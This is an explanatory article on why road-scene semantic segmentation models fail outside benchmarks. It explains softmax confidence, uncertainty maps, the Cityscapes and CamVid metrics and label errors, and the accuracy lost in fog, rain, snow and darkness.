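# Reliability of road-scene segmentation models: why they fail outside the benchmark and how their outputs come to be trusted

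## What does a segmentation model do in a vehicle, and what would make it reliable?

Semantic segmentation is the computer vision task of assigning every pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list. For street scenes, the list includes road, pavement, building, person, car and traffic sign. The output is a label map, which is the same size as the camera image but has a class instead of a colour at each pixel. Driver assistance systems and self-driving vehicles can use this map to work out where the road surface ends and what is on it.

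Today's segmentation models are neural networks that learn from images people have labelled by hand. They label most pixels correctly on test images that resemble the training images. But vehicles also drive at night, in fog and past things that nobody labelled, and there the networks make many more mistakes, often with high confidence.

### From the camera image to the label map

Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich describe a 2026 model in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*. They trained it on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from German cities. Each image measures 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so the model has to label about 2.1 million pixels per image.

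The first part of the model, the encoder, turns the image into features, which are lists of numbers describing what is visible at each place. Landgraf and colleagues took their encoder from SAM2 (Segment Anything Model 2), a large network already trained on very many general images. The encoder cuts the image into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, adds the patch's position and passes everything through four stages. The early stages keep fine detail. The later ones are coarser but take in more of the surroundings, which help the model tell whether a grey patch is road, a wall or the side of a lorry.

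The decoder then merges the coarse and fine features into one map. A final layer uses the features at each position to compute one score per class, the logit. It does this at a lower resolution than the camera image, and the model then stretches the result to full size by interpolating between neighbouring values. *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Some and Namboodiri, 2024) describes this shortcut as general practice. It saves computing time but probably loses some precision on thin objects. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, the full-size result contains about 40 million logits per image. The whole pass takes 59 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 80 centimetres.

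Logits have no fixed scale. The softmax function converts the logits of one pixel into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $C$ is the number of classes. A pixel's probabilities always add up to 100%. The model gives the pixel the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the softmax confidence. Some and Namboodiri note that almost no segmentation model offers any other measure of how far to trust a label.

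Take a pixel for which only three classes exist, with logits of 3, 1 and 0:

| Class | Logit | $e^{z}$ | Probability | Loss if this class is the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 3 | 20.09 | 84.4% | 0.17 |
| Person | 1 | 2.72 | 11.4% | 2.17 |
| Car | 0 | 1.00 | 4.2% | 3.17 |

The pixel becomes road. The last column shows what happens to it in training. Landgraf and colleagues, like most developers, use the cross-entropy loss:

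$$L = -\frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_N}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of pixels, and $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the class the human annotator chose for pixel $i$, so the loss depends only on the probabilities of the annotated classes. For the pixel in this example, the loss is small if the annotator marked it as road and almost thirteen times as large if the annotator marked it as person. In the second case, the training procedure changes the network's weights so that the logit for person rises and the logit for road falls. The procedure repeats this over thousands of images.

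Some newer models, such as OneFormer, first predict whole regions, each with a class, and then combine them. They still assign every pixel one class from a fixed list.

### Why every pixel receives a known label

The softmax function scores each class only relative to the others on the list. Subtracting 10 from each logit in the example makes them −7, −9 and −10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The pixel is still labelled road with 84.4% confidence, even though such low logits might suggest that no class fits. The list has no entry for "none of these", so a sofa on the motorway is labelled car, road, building or whichever other class scores highest.

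The treatment of leftover pixels in training adds to the problem. Cityscapes defines 30 classes, of which researchers normally use 19. The remaining pixels go into a "void" group, which the loss ignores. On the road the model still labels the things in that group, even though training never penalised it for labelling them absurdly. Better architectures have not removed this limit. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that convolutional and transformer models both perform well on familiar scenes but do not solve the open-world problem on their own. The paper is one of many attempts to add a detector for unknown objects.

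### What vehicles do with the labels

In the classical design of a self-driving vehicle, separate modules handle perception, planning and control. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the perception module detects and classifies objects, identifies the drivable area, and estimates the position and speed of other road users. Segmentation helps with the first two tasks. Pixels labelled "road" show the planner where the vehicle may drive, and the borders between classes outline kerbs, lanes and obstacles.

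The labels also help identify what other sensors measure. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, which gives the geometry of the surroundings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the camera's contribution the "semantic overlay" on this geometry. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the software in Waymo's driverless taxis matches lidar measurements to the corresponding camera pixels to locate each object in space.

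Segmentation models can also serve as a check on object detectors. A detector trained on cars, buses and pedestrians can miss a rickshaw, or a cyclist who has fallen over. *SceneSeg*, a freely available model, therefore learns only three classes (foreground object, background and drivable road) and passes on only the first. Its developers claim robust performance in heavy rain, snow and low light, but they report that the overlap between predicted and true foreground objects falls from 61% on Mapillary, a varied collection of street scenes, to 47% on ACDC and 36% on MUSES, two datasets that concentrate on bad weather and darkness.

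Several manufacturers have replaced the separate perception module with an end-to-end system, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving commands or a planned path. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes a network that turns video from eight cameras, navigation instructions and the vehicle's speed into steering and acceleration. Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, objects to separate modules because too much information is lost between them, including the uncertainty of the measurements. He gives the example of chickens at the roadside, whose leg movements show whether they are about to cross, though no engineer would want to build a detector for chicken legs. A label map loses information in this way because it contains only one class per pixel, so the planner doesn't receive the probabilities of the other 18 classes.

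Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the same approach. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner that needs no label map. It compresses the features from all cameras into a small set of tokens, which two decoders use to propose and score possible paths.

An end-to-end network can also include segmentation. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) reports that some developers train the network to segment scenes as an auxiliary task, because this improves robustness and makes the network easier to interpret. The term "end-to-end" is also used loosely. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that many systems described this way keep structured intermediate results, such as maps of occupied space.

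Waymo, for example, trains its network as a whole, but according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the network still outputs objects, semantic attributes and elements of the road layout, which allow safety checks during the drive. Waymo does not specify whether these outputs include a class for every pixel. A Waymo manager told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet the company's safety bar. Axios adds that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo, which has a head start of many years. Understanding AI suggests that the companies differ less than either side admits, but that separate outputs have a practical advantage, because engineers who know what is in a scene can check whether the perception module found all of it.

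Other suppliers run both designs. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software combines an end-to-end network with a safety-certified perception and planning stack, and the company names the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first car to use both. Fully modular perception remains common in open platforms such as Autoware and Apollo, according to the survey *To New Beginnings* (2025). Segmentation is still an explicit output in Autoware. *AutoSeg Vision Foundation Model with OpenADKit* (2025), from the ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Conference, announces a network that outputs segmentation along with lane detection, a 3D estimate of the scene and a predicted path.

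Tests of stand-alone segmentation models thus apply directly to modular systems and to safety layers like SceneSeg. They are indirect evidence about a network like Tesla's, which has to pick out the same people and kerbs from the same kind of images but produces no label map in which to count errors. Elluswamy mentions probes as a substitute, such as a 3D reconstruction of the scene from the same network, which engineers can inspect after a failure.

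### Accuracy under change, and a usable signal of doubt

Researchers disagree on what "reliable" covers. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) include robustness, calibration (agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy), and the detection of wrong labels and unknown objects. In *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf and Ulrich (2026) use the word only for the match between confidence and correctness, and treat robustness separately.

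The broader meaning of reliability is more useful for a vehicle because it requires the model both to stay accurate when conditions change and to signal where its labels may be wrong. If the model flagged all its errors but failed in every rain shower, the car would keep stopping. Without those flags, the planner would act on the wrong labels even if the model labelled 95% of the pixels correctly in the rain.

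The signal is usually an uncertainty map, an image that gives each pixel a number for how doubtful its label is. In a typical street scene, the middle of the road is dark, meaning little doubt, and the outlines of cars and people are bright. Some and Namboodiri found many of the wrong labels along such outlines.

A model's uncertainty estimates can improve while its accuracy stays the same. Landgraf and Ulrich trained six models with and without CutMix, a technique that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another together with its labels. The smallest version of DeepLabV3+, an established convolutional network, reached 74.3% mIoU (a measure of overlap between predicted and true areas) both times. To test the uncertainty maps, they split each image at its median uncertainty. The more uncertain half contained 73% of the wrong pixels without CutMix and 84% with it. Random uncertainty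 values would give 50%. This share also rose for four of the other five models. It did not rise for the largest model, which Landgraf and Ulrich attribute to an unlucky choice of the saved training state.

The SAM2-based model of Landgraf and colleagues shows the reverse. Its mIoU fell from 76.6% on normal Cityscapes images to 46.7% on similar scenes with synthetic rain, while the share of wrong pixels that lay in the half of the image the model was less certain about rose slightly, from 76% to 81%. This helps only a little, since a vehicle can hardly act on a warning that covers half of every image.

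In 2023, De Jorge and colleagues compared a wide range of older and newer architectures and found that the recent ones were clearly more robust, but not better overall at estimating their own uncertainty. The SAM2-based model is from a later generation, but Landgraf and colleagues still judge its confidence and uncertainty values insufficient and inconsistent across different kinds of scenes.

### Known classes in new conditions, and unknown objects

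Fog, darkness or the streets of another country can make an image unfamiliar to a model by changing how cars and roads look, even though the model's classes still cover them. This is called a domain shift. An image can also contain an object that belongs to none of the classes, such as a deer or a loose tyre for a model trained on Cityscapes. *Generalize or Detect?* (2024) uses the terms covariate shift, where the distribution of the images changes but the set of labels does not, and semantic shift, where new categories appear. Both shifts can occur in the same image, such as one of a deer on a foggy road.

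The model should label a car in fog correctly, but it has no correct label for the deer, so the most useful output there is high uncertainty at exactly the deer's pixels. The location matters because, as *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) points out, a method that reports only the presence of an unknown object is of limited use to the systems that have to respond.

It is difficult for one model to handle fog and also detect a deer, because both produce features that differ from those in training. A model taught to disregard unusual appearance copes better with the fog but may overlook the deer, while a model with an alarm for everything unusual will catch the deer but may also flag the whole foggy street. *Generalize or Detect?* tries to resolve this by training on synthetic images that contain both kinds of change, so that the model keeps its labels stable under new conditions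 but remains uncertain about new objects.

Which of the two cases an object falls into depends on the class list. A rickshaw belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, so it is an unknown object there. For SceneSeg, which has only three classes, the same rickshaw belongs to the known class of foreground objects. A cyclist lying on the road is harder to assign, because Cityscapes has classes for both rider and bicycle, but its images rarely show them in this position. A detection rate for unknown objects therefore means little without the list of classes the model learned.

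## What do Cityscapes and CamVid measure, and what can a high score hide?

The mIoU figures given so far for DeepLabV3+ and the SAM2-based model come from Cityscapes, the most popular test of road-scene segmentation. Research on uncertainty also uses CamVid, which is older and far smaller. Each dataset contains camera images with hand-drawn labels, conventionally split into training and test sets. A score on either measures how closely a model's labels match the annotators' in scenes that resemble the training images.

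### CamVid: 701 frames from Cambridge

The official page for CamVid (the Cambridge-driving Labeled Video Database), the University of Cambridge's *Motion-based Segmentation and Recognition Dataset*, describes it as the first collection of videos with semantic class labels. A camera in a car filmed just over ten minutes of driving. Volunteers used purpose-built software to paint the classes onto 701 frames, and a second person checked each result. They labelled one frame per second, plus a short stretch at 15 frames per second.

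CamVid's volunteers labelled 32 classes, but researchers normally test on 11: building, tree, sky, car, sign, road, pedestrian, fence, pole, pavement and cyclist. The shorter list drops the separate classes for children, animals, prams and traffic cones.

Sturgess, Alahari and colleagues (2009), in *Combining Appearance and Structure from Motion Features for Road Scene Understanding*, give an early division into training and test frames, which they took over from the dataset's creators:

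| Drive | Light | Labelled frames | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0006R0 | Day | 101 | Training |
| 0016E5 | Day | 204 | Training |
| 0001TP, first half | Dusk | 62 | Training |
| 0001TP, second half | Dusk | 62 | Test |
| Seq05VD | Day | 171 | Test |
| 0016E5, at 15 frames per second | Day | 101 | Left out |

More than a quarter of the test frames thus come from the second half of a drive whose first half was used for training. Later work keeps the 367 training and 233 test frames and adds a validation set of 101, which developers use to choose settings. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation in Videos* (Huang, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) uses this version and shrinks all frames to 480 by 360 pixels. The validation set has the same number of frames as the stretch that Sturgess and colleagues left out. If they are the same frames, they cover less than seven seconds of one drive,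 which also supplies more than half of the training frames.

CamVid became a standard because it came early. *SegNet* (Badrinarayanan, Handa and Cipolla, 2015), which presents one of the first neural networks for this task, describes older methods that researchers had already tried on CamVid. Those methods relied on hand-designed features, so researchers could use CamVid to compare the old approach directly with neural networks.

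### Cityscapes: 5,000 images from 27 cities

Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, recorded street scenes in 50 cities, most in Germany and some in neighbouring countries. The 5,000 finely labelled images come from only 27 of these cities. Another 20,000 images, with coarse labels for extra training, come from the other 23.

For the fine labels, annotators drew polygons around every object, working from background to foreground so that they traced each border only once. Drawing and checking took more than an hour and a half per image. For the coarse labels, they had less than seven minutes per image and left out many pixels near object borders.

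Scoring, like training, ignores void pixels, which include regions where the annotators were unsure what they saw. Cordts and colleagues also left out classes that were too rare to score. Both decisions are reasonable for comparing models fairly, but they make the test easier than real driving, where a vehicle must handle even the regions that a person with plenty of time could not identify.

Of the 5,000 images, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. Each city belongs to only one of these groups, so a model can't score well by remembering particular streets. The test labels are secret. According to Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite*, researchers upload their results to a server, which scores and ranks them. Many papers report only the score on the validation images, whose labels are public.

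The test cities are new to the model, but the type of camera, its position behind the windscreen and the region of Europe are the same as in training. All images show daytime scenes from spring, summer or autumn. Cordts and colleagues avoided heavy rain and snow, which they thought needed specialised techniques and datasets. Other researchers have since built datasets for bad weather, night, other countries and unknown objects.

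Even within these limits, the light may affect the score. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on the 500 validation images and tested it on different parts of the test set. The size and location of the city changed the result by less than 1.5 percentage points. The network scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, and 4.5 points higher on images from cold days. Cordts and colleagues suspect that the softer light of cloudy days made the scenes easier.

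Cityscapes replaced the older datasets mainly because of its size. Its fine labels cover 9.4 billion pixels, about 15 times as many as CamVid's, even after enlarging the CamVid frames to their original format. *SYNTHIA*, with more than 13,000 labelled images, came closer to Cityscapes in scale, but its images are computer-generated. *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) describes this as a major limitation for driverless cars. The survey counted more than 100 entries in the Cityscapes ranking.

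The larger dataset also produced better models for the smaller ones. Cordts and colleagues tested a network trained only on Cityscapes on CamVid. On average, it correctly labelled 72.6% of the pixels in each class, compared with 62.9% for the best result previously reported.

### Pixel accuracy and mIoU

Pixel accuracy is the fraction of scored pixels that the model labels correctly. Road and buildings fill much of a street scene, so this figure can be very high even if the model misses most of the people.

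Intersection over union (IoU) rates each class separately. For class $c$, true positives ($TP$) are the pixels that the model correctly labels as $c$. False positives ($FP$) are pixels of other classes that it labels as $c$, and false negatives ($FN$) are pixels of $c$ that it labels as something else. With $i$ running over all images in the test set and $C$ as the number of classes:

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_i TP_{i,c}}{\sum_i \left(TP_{i,c} + FP_{i,c} + FN_{i,c}\right)} \qquad\qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \text{IoU}_c$$

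Suppose a test consists of 1,000,000 pixels with three classes, and the model's only mistake is to label 3,000 person pixels as road:

| Class | Pixels of this class | Correctly labelled (TP) | Wrongly labelled as this class (FP) | Missed (FN) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 700,000 | 700,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 99.6% |
| Building | 295,000 | 295,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Person | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 40% |

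Pixel accuracy is 997,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 99.7%. The mIoU is the average of the last column, about 80%. It shows the failure because it gives the person class the same weight as the road class, which has 140 times as many pixels.

The more classes a benchmark has, the less each one affects the mean IoU (mIoU). If a model had an IoU of 100% on 18 of the 19 Cityscapes classes and 40% on persons, its mIoU would still be 96.8%. Anyone interested in pedestrians therefore has to look at the IoU for the person class.

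Another option is to calculate the accuracy for each class and average the results. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) report in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* that PASCAL VOC, an influential image recognition contest, did this in 2007 and switched to mIoU a year later. Class accuracy ignores false positives, so a model that drew every person far too large would lose no accuracy in the person class.

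IoU is calculated from pixel totals for the whole test set, so missing one person hardly changes it. If people cover 1,000,000 pixels in the test set and the model misses one distant pedestrian of 400 pixels (about 11 wide and 36 tall), person IoU falls by about 0.04 percentage points and the mIoU over 19 classes by about 0.002. When Wang and colleagues trained the same DeepLabV3+ model several times, its mIoU on Cityscapes varied by about 0.17 points either way. The model would have to miss about 80 such pedestrians to lower its mIoU by that much.

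IoU also doesn't distinguish between different kinds of mistake. In the three-class example, the 3,000 missing pixels could be a thin strip around each of ten people the model found, or they could be three entire people. Person IoU is 40% in both cases, but only in the second is anyone absent from the label map.

### Errors and disagreements in the labels

All these scores are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. To check the labels' quality, Cordts and colleagues had 30 images labelled twice, by different annotators. The two sets of labels matched on 96% of all pixels, and on 98% after excluding pixels that either annotator had marked as void. Two per cent of a Cityscapes image is about 40,000 pixels, enough to cover a hundred pedestrians of the size in the example above.

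Some disagreement is unavoidable at the borders between objects, where one pixel can contain part of a coat and part of the wall behind it. *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (Rottmann and Reese, 2022) treats labels at object edges as inherently uncertain, so it looks for more serious errors, in which a whole object has the wrong class or is missing from the labels.

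Rottmann and Reese's method starts with a trained segmentation network and finds regions where its prediction differs from the annotation. A second model then estimates the probability that the prediction is correct, based on the region's shape and the network's confidence. Rottmann and Reese reviewed the 200 most suspicious regions in each of the training and validation sets. Counting only the cases they had no doubt about, they found 115 label errors in the training set and 106 in the validation set. Since more than half of the validation candidates were real errors, they expected to find more further down the list.

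Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*. They deliberately deleted objects from the labels, changed the classes of others and added objects that do not exist, then trained a network to find these errors. They reviewed the possible errors flagged by this network and the older method, and found 459 real ones in the 500 validation images, an average of nearly one per image. They do not claim that the list is complete.

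Finding such errors still takes a lot of human work. The new network detected 96% of the errors that Penquitt and colleagues had planted, and 40% of its alarms were correct. It detected 70% of the 459 real errors, but fewer than 7% of its alarms in that case were correct, so a reviewer has to check about 15 alarms to find one error.

The 459 annotation errors probably have little effect on the overall score. If each covered 2,000 pixels, together they would cover less than 0.1% of the pixels in the validation images. They matter more for small classes such as traffic lights, and for anyone who studies individual failures. If the annotator missed a pedestrian and the model found him, the detection is counted as a false alarm.

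Annotators also leave some pixels unlabelled by mistake. Lad and Mueller (2023), in *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model*, found Cityscapes images with unlabelled parts of the road, the sky, a car or the pavement. The evaluation skips such pixels, so a model's predictions there don't affect its score.

CamVid has received less scrutiny of this kind, but its labels aren't flawless either. The University of Waikato, which offers a script for converting the dataset, leaves out one of the 701 frames because its label image contains colours that don't match any class.

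### Scores per object, per image and by distance

IoU favours large objects, so Cityscapes adds a second score, the instance-level IoU (iIoU), for classes in which annotators marked each object individually, such as people and vehicles. The iIoU weights each correct or missed pixel by the average object size in its class, divided by the size of the object it belongs to. If an average person covers 4,000 pixels, each pixel of a 400-pixel pedestrian counts ten times. False positives keep their normal weight because a segmentation model does not assign them to any particular object.

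An experiment by Cordts and colleagues shows the difference. They took the annotators' own labels, reduced them to a lower resolution, enlarged them again and scored the result as if it came from a model:

| Reduction in width and height | mIoU | Mean iIoU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 97.2% | 92.6% |
| 8 times | 90.7% | 82.8% |
| 16 times | 84.6% | 70.8% |
| 32 times | 75.4% | 53.7% |

The two columns average over different classes, so the gap within a row is hard to interpret. But the iIoU falls faster from row to row, because a coarse grid loses small objects first. Among the models of 2016, the winner depended on the score. *Dilated10* led on mIoU with 67.1%, compared with 66.4% for a model from Adelaide, but the Adelaide model led on iIoU, with 46.7% compared with 42.0%.

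Wang and colleagues compute IoU separately for each image and then average the results. Suppose a model perfectly labels a nearby pedestrian of 50,000 pixels in one image and misses a distant pedestrian of 400 pixels in another. The usual formula gives a person IoU of 99.2%, while the average over the two images is 50%.

To test this idea, they trained 15 networks on 12 datasets, including Cityscapes and CamVid. These are their results for three of the networks on Cityscapes:

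| Model | mIoU, usual formula | mIoU, averaged over images | Truck IoU, usual formula | Truck IoU, averaged over images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 80.9% | 70.2% | 84.9% | 55.3% |
| DeepLabV3 | 80.1% | 69.1% | 81.5% | 53.9% |
| UNet | 77.1% | 68.8% | 65.6% | 53.0% |

UNet scores 16 points lower than DeepLabV3 on trucks by the usual formula, but the gap is less than one point when scores are averaged over images. Wang and colleagues explain that UNet processes only a limited part of the image at once, so it segments large, close trucks poorly but small, distant ones well. A developer who saw only the usual score would conclude that UNet is bad at trucks in general. But a truck close ahead is more urgent than a distant one, so the usual score is arguably the better guide in this case.

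A change in training can also improve the new scores while barely affecting the usual one. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, DeepLabV3+ reached 80.7% mIoU by the usual formula and 67.6% averaged over images. When Wang and colleagues added a loss that measures the overlap within each image, the usual mIoU rose by only 0.2 points, which is within the variation between training runs, but the average over images rose by 2.6 points.

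Most of the 15 networks kept their rank or moved only slightly when Wang and colleagues averaged scores over images. The usual mIoU is thus a fair guide to which architecture is better overall, but it doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do on the next image, where the result for a given class may be far lower.

Wang and colleagues go further and propose scores that consider only a model's worst images. On PASCAL Context, a dataset of everyday scenes, the 15 networks had average per-image scores between 46% and 60%. All of them scored zero on the worst 1% of images for each class. Wang and colleagues see such cases as an obstacle to using neural networks where safety is critical.

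Averaging IoU over images can also hide errors. An image that contains no people is left out of the person score, even if the model reports several. The mislabeled pixels still lower the IoU of the road or other class that is really there, but only slightly if that class is large. The model in a vehicle that brakes for pedestrians who aren't there could therefore have a good person score. The usual formula, by contrast, counts these pixels as false positives for the person class.

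For datasets that label objects individually, Wang and colleagues also compute a score for each object. They have to estimate part of it by dividing the false positives in an image among its objects in proportion to their size. The results are usually close to the average over images, so they recommend that simpler average for most purposes.

None of these scores accounts for distance. Giving small objects more weight increases the influence of distant pedestrians on the score, but a pedestrian 100 metres away then counts as much as one 20 metres away, even though the nearer one matters far more for driving in city traffic. Size in the image is also an unreliable guide to distance, because a nearby child can cover as many pixels as a lorry further away.

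Cityscapes includes stereo images, from which researchers can calculate how far away objects are. In a related task, where a model has to outline each person and vehicle separately, Cordts and colleagues use these distances to report additional results for objects within 100 and 50 metres. Their best baseline in 2016 achieved an average precision of 4.6% for all objects and 10.3% for those within 50 metres. A distance limit would also be useful for ordinary segmentation, for example to measure the share of pedestrians within braking distance that a model finds.

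### Do the best scores still tell models apart?

The best Cityscapes score in 2016 was 67.1%. In November 2025, VLTSeg led HyperAI's *Semantic Segmentation On Cityscapes*, a ranking compiled from published papers, with 86.4%. VLTSeg builds on CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and their captions. The next four models were MetaPrompt-SD (86.2%), InternImage-H (86.1%), HS3-Fuse (85.8%) and InverseForm (85.6%).

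The top scores have almost stopped rising. In 2022, Rottmann and Reese searched for label errors with a network that scored 86.8%, which is no lower than the best score in the ranking three years later. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since results on the validation and test images can differ. Newer models are not necessarily built to set a record. In June 2026, Ultralytics gave 83.6% as the best result of its YOLO26 models on the validation images.

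CamVid has no official ranking with a test server. All its labels are public, and its official page doesn't collect results. In 2018, Huang and colleagues called Tiramisu, a convolutional network, the state of the art, but scores from different papers are hard to compare. Sturgess and colleagues reported a pixel accuracy of 84% in 2009, which can't be converted into mIoU. Huang and colleagues reduced the image size, which affects how well a model can recognise thin poles and distant people. Even if the scores were comparable, small differences would mean little because the test set has only 233 frames from two drives.

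On Cityscapes, a gap of five or ten points still indicates a better model for daytime streets in central Europe. The gaps between the top entries are too small to show which model is better. The two leading entries are 0.2 points apart, and when Wang and colleagues trained a single model repeatedly, its score shifted by 0.06 to 0.36 points. They also point out that published models often come from a single training run, so a first place may be partly luck.

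It is unclear how much models can still improve. The 98% agreement between annotators is pixel accuracy, and their mIoU could be considerably lower. The reduced-resolution experiment gives a rough sense of scale, since human labels on a grid 16 times coarser than the image score 84.6%, slightly below today's best models. A model that draws sharp outlines but misses some objects entirely might get the same score, so a developer cannot tell from the mIoU alone whether a model's errors are coarse outlines or missed objects.

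The gaps between the leading models are also tiny compared with the effect of a change in conditions. First and fifth place in the 2025 ranking are 0.8 points apart, while synthetic rain alone lowered the SAM2-based model's score by 30 points.

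## How much accuracy is lost when weather, light or place changes?

A segmentation model trained only on Cityscapes can lose more than half of its mIoU in bad weather or at night. HRNet, a convolutional network, scores 80.4% on Cityscapes but scored 35.3% when Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues tested it on images of real fog, rain, snow and darkness in *ACDC* (2021). Models in 2026 do much better, mainly because developers start from networks pre-trained on very large image collections and often add unlabelled bad-weather images to the training data.

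### Test sets for bad weather, darkness and other countries

ACDC (Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences) was recorded over several days of driving in Switzerland, mostly in towns but also on motorways and in the countryside. It has 4,006 labelled images, split about equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the stretches of driving where the condition was intense. They labelled the images with the 19 Cityscapes classes, so researchers can test a Cityscapes model on ACDC without changing it.

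They also drove each route again on a clear day and used GPS to find the matching image. This helped the annotators, who labelled a black area in a night image as road if the daytime image showed road there. A later, extended edition adds labels for 1,503 of the clear images.

The older datasets are smaller or less specialised. Dark Zurich has only 201 finely labelled night images. WildDash covers more kinds of difficult conditions, and its second edition has 5,000 labelled images. BDD100K has 10,000 images with segmentation labels, but only 345 show night scenes. Sakaridis and colleagues also found severe errors in the labels of its bad-weather images. IDD, the India Driving Dataset, shows Indian roads, so a model trained on Cityscapes is tested on unfamiliar-looking streets and unknown objects at the same time.

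Another approach is to alter the Cityscapes images artificially. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019) applied 19 kinds of blur, noise, weather effects, colour changes and lens distortion, most of them at five levels of severity. The street and the camera position stay the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from the alteration.

### Cityscapes models on ACDC

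These are the mIoU scores on ACDC of five networks trained only on Cityscapes. They date from 2021 and describe an older generation of models:

| Model | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4% | 29.0% | 52.6% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 41.6% |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5% | 30.1% | 44.5% | 40.2% | 38.0% |
| HRNet | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% | 35.3% |
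| DANet | 34.7% | 19.1% | 41.5% | 33.3% | 33.1% |

Every network did worst at night. HRNet came fourth of five here, but when Sakaridis and colleagues trained four of the networks on ACDC itself, HRNet scored highest, at 75.0%. They suspected that HRNet was large enough to overfit to Cityscapes, so they trained it on both datasets together. It then scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC. The same architecture can therefore handle both datasets, and the 35.3% it scored on ACDC after training only on Cityscapes reflects what is missing from the Cityscapes data.

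The clear images in ACDC show roughly how much of the loss is due to bad weather and darkness. DeepLabv2, trained on Cityscapes, scored 51.7% on the clear images and 38.0% on those taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness, a drop of about 14 points. A newer network based on SegFormer, a transformer model, dropped about 12 points, from 68.4% to 56.8%. The comparison isn't perfect, because the camera was in front of the windscreen on clear days and at night, but behind it in fog, rain and snow.

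Even in clear weather, both models lost accuracy when the camera and place changed. After training on 800 labelled clear images from ACDC, DeepLabv2 scored 62.5%, 11 points more than after training on Cityscapes. The SegFormer-based network scored 72.4%, a gain of 4 points. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute the difference to the camera, since Switzerland, where ACDC was recorded, looks much like the Cityscapes region. But ACDC contains more rural roads and motorways, so the scenes may explain part of the difference.

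Accuracy varied little between the Cityscapes test cities, which showed that the choice of city matters little within central Europe. We can't use this result to predict accuracy on roads in India, where traffic, road surfaces and verges are all different.

### Why unfamiliar images cause errors

Training with a cross-entropy loss reinforces any visual cue that predicts the annotators' labels, even one that would fail at night or with another camera. Several experiments have tested which cues the networks depend on by changing one property of the image at a time.

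**Camera and exposure.** In 2019, Leipnitz, Strutz and Jokisch, in *Performance Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Semantic Image Segmentation*, took eight networks trained on Cityscapes and changed only the brightness, contrast or saturation of the validation images. To change the brightness, they added the same number $b$ to the red, green and blue values of every pixel and cut off the result at 0 and 255:

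$$R' = \max(\min(R + b,\ 255),\ 0)$$

Cityscapes images are rather dark, with average colour values between 72 and 83. With $b = -50$, neighbouring pixel values of 40 and 20 both become 0, so the edge between them disappears. All eight networks lost a lot of accuracy when the images became darker. When the images became brighter, only ICNet, a network built for speed, lost noticeable accuracy. Changes in saturation reduced accuracy the most overall, even though they don't move any objects. DeepLabv3+ was the most robust to all three changes.

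Road, pavement and sky have no typical shape, so a network has to recognise them largely by their surface, which rain and snow change. Kamann and Rother cite earlier experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, in which networks trained to classify photographs relied more on local texture than on object shape. Networks that relied more on shape coped better with damaged images.

Kamann and Rother's own results fit this explanation. Here are the mIoU scores of three networks on altered Cityscapes images, averaged over the levels of severity (only the three mildest levels for noise):

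| Alteration | DeepLabv3+ (Xception-71) | PSPNet | GSCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 78.8% | 80.9% |
| Realistic lens blur | 76.4% | 76.9% | 80.3% |
| Lens distortion | 71.0% | 43.4% | 42.7% |
| Brightness | 68.0% | 60.4% | 75.9% |
| Artificial fog | 64.1% | 34.4% | 67.9% |
| Saturation | 47.1% | 30.6% | 70.7% |
| Artificial snow | 18.8% | 8.4% | 12.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 14.9% | 11.0% | 5.5% |

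Gaussian noise reduced all three scores to 15% or less. It covers fine texture but leaves large shapes recognisable. However, it damages object edges too, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of texture.

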